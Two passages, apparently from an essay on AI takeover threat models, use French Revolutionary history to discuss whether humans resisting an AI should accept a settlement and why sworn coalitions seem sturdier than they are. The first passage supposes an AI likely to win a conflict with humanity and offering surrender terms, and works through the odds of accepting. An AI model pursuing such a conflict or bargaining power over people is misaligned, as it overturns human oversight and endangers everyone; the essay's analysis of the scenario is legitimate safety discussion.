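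People who have closed off retreat may also be unable to accept a reasonable settlement. Early in 1793 the deputy Jean-Baptiste Boyer-Fonfrède wrote of the war, "We reject any thought of compromise." French armies were retreating within weeks, and in October his political opponents sent him to the guillotine. Suppose an AI with a 65 per cent chance of winning offered a settlement worth 60 to everyone. Loyal people can expect 35 by fighting on. If they would get nothing should the AI break the terms, they should accept if they think it more than about 58 per cent likely to keep them. A group that had made settlement impossible would have to refuse even if it trusted the AI completely. Pecorino finds that leaving an opponent an escape route can benefit both sides, which is a reason for humans not to make surrender pointless for a losing AI.

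The famous cases also make oaths look more reliable than they probably are, because people tend to remember the coalitions that won. In January 1792 the deputies of France's Legislative Assembly swore to defend the constitution to the death. Adrien Colson, who seems to have been in the hall, thought the scene more dramatic than the Tennis Court Oath. Seven months later an uprising in Paris brought down the monarchy that the constitution depended on, and the same assembly suspended the king. Hardly anyone now remembers the assembly's oath, and groups whose members gave in sooner may have left no record of their oaths at all.
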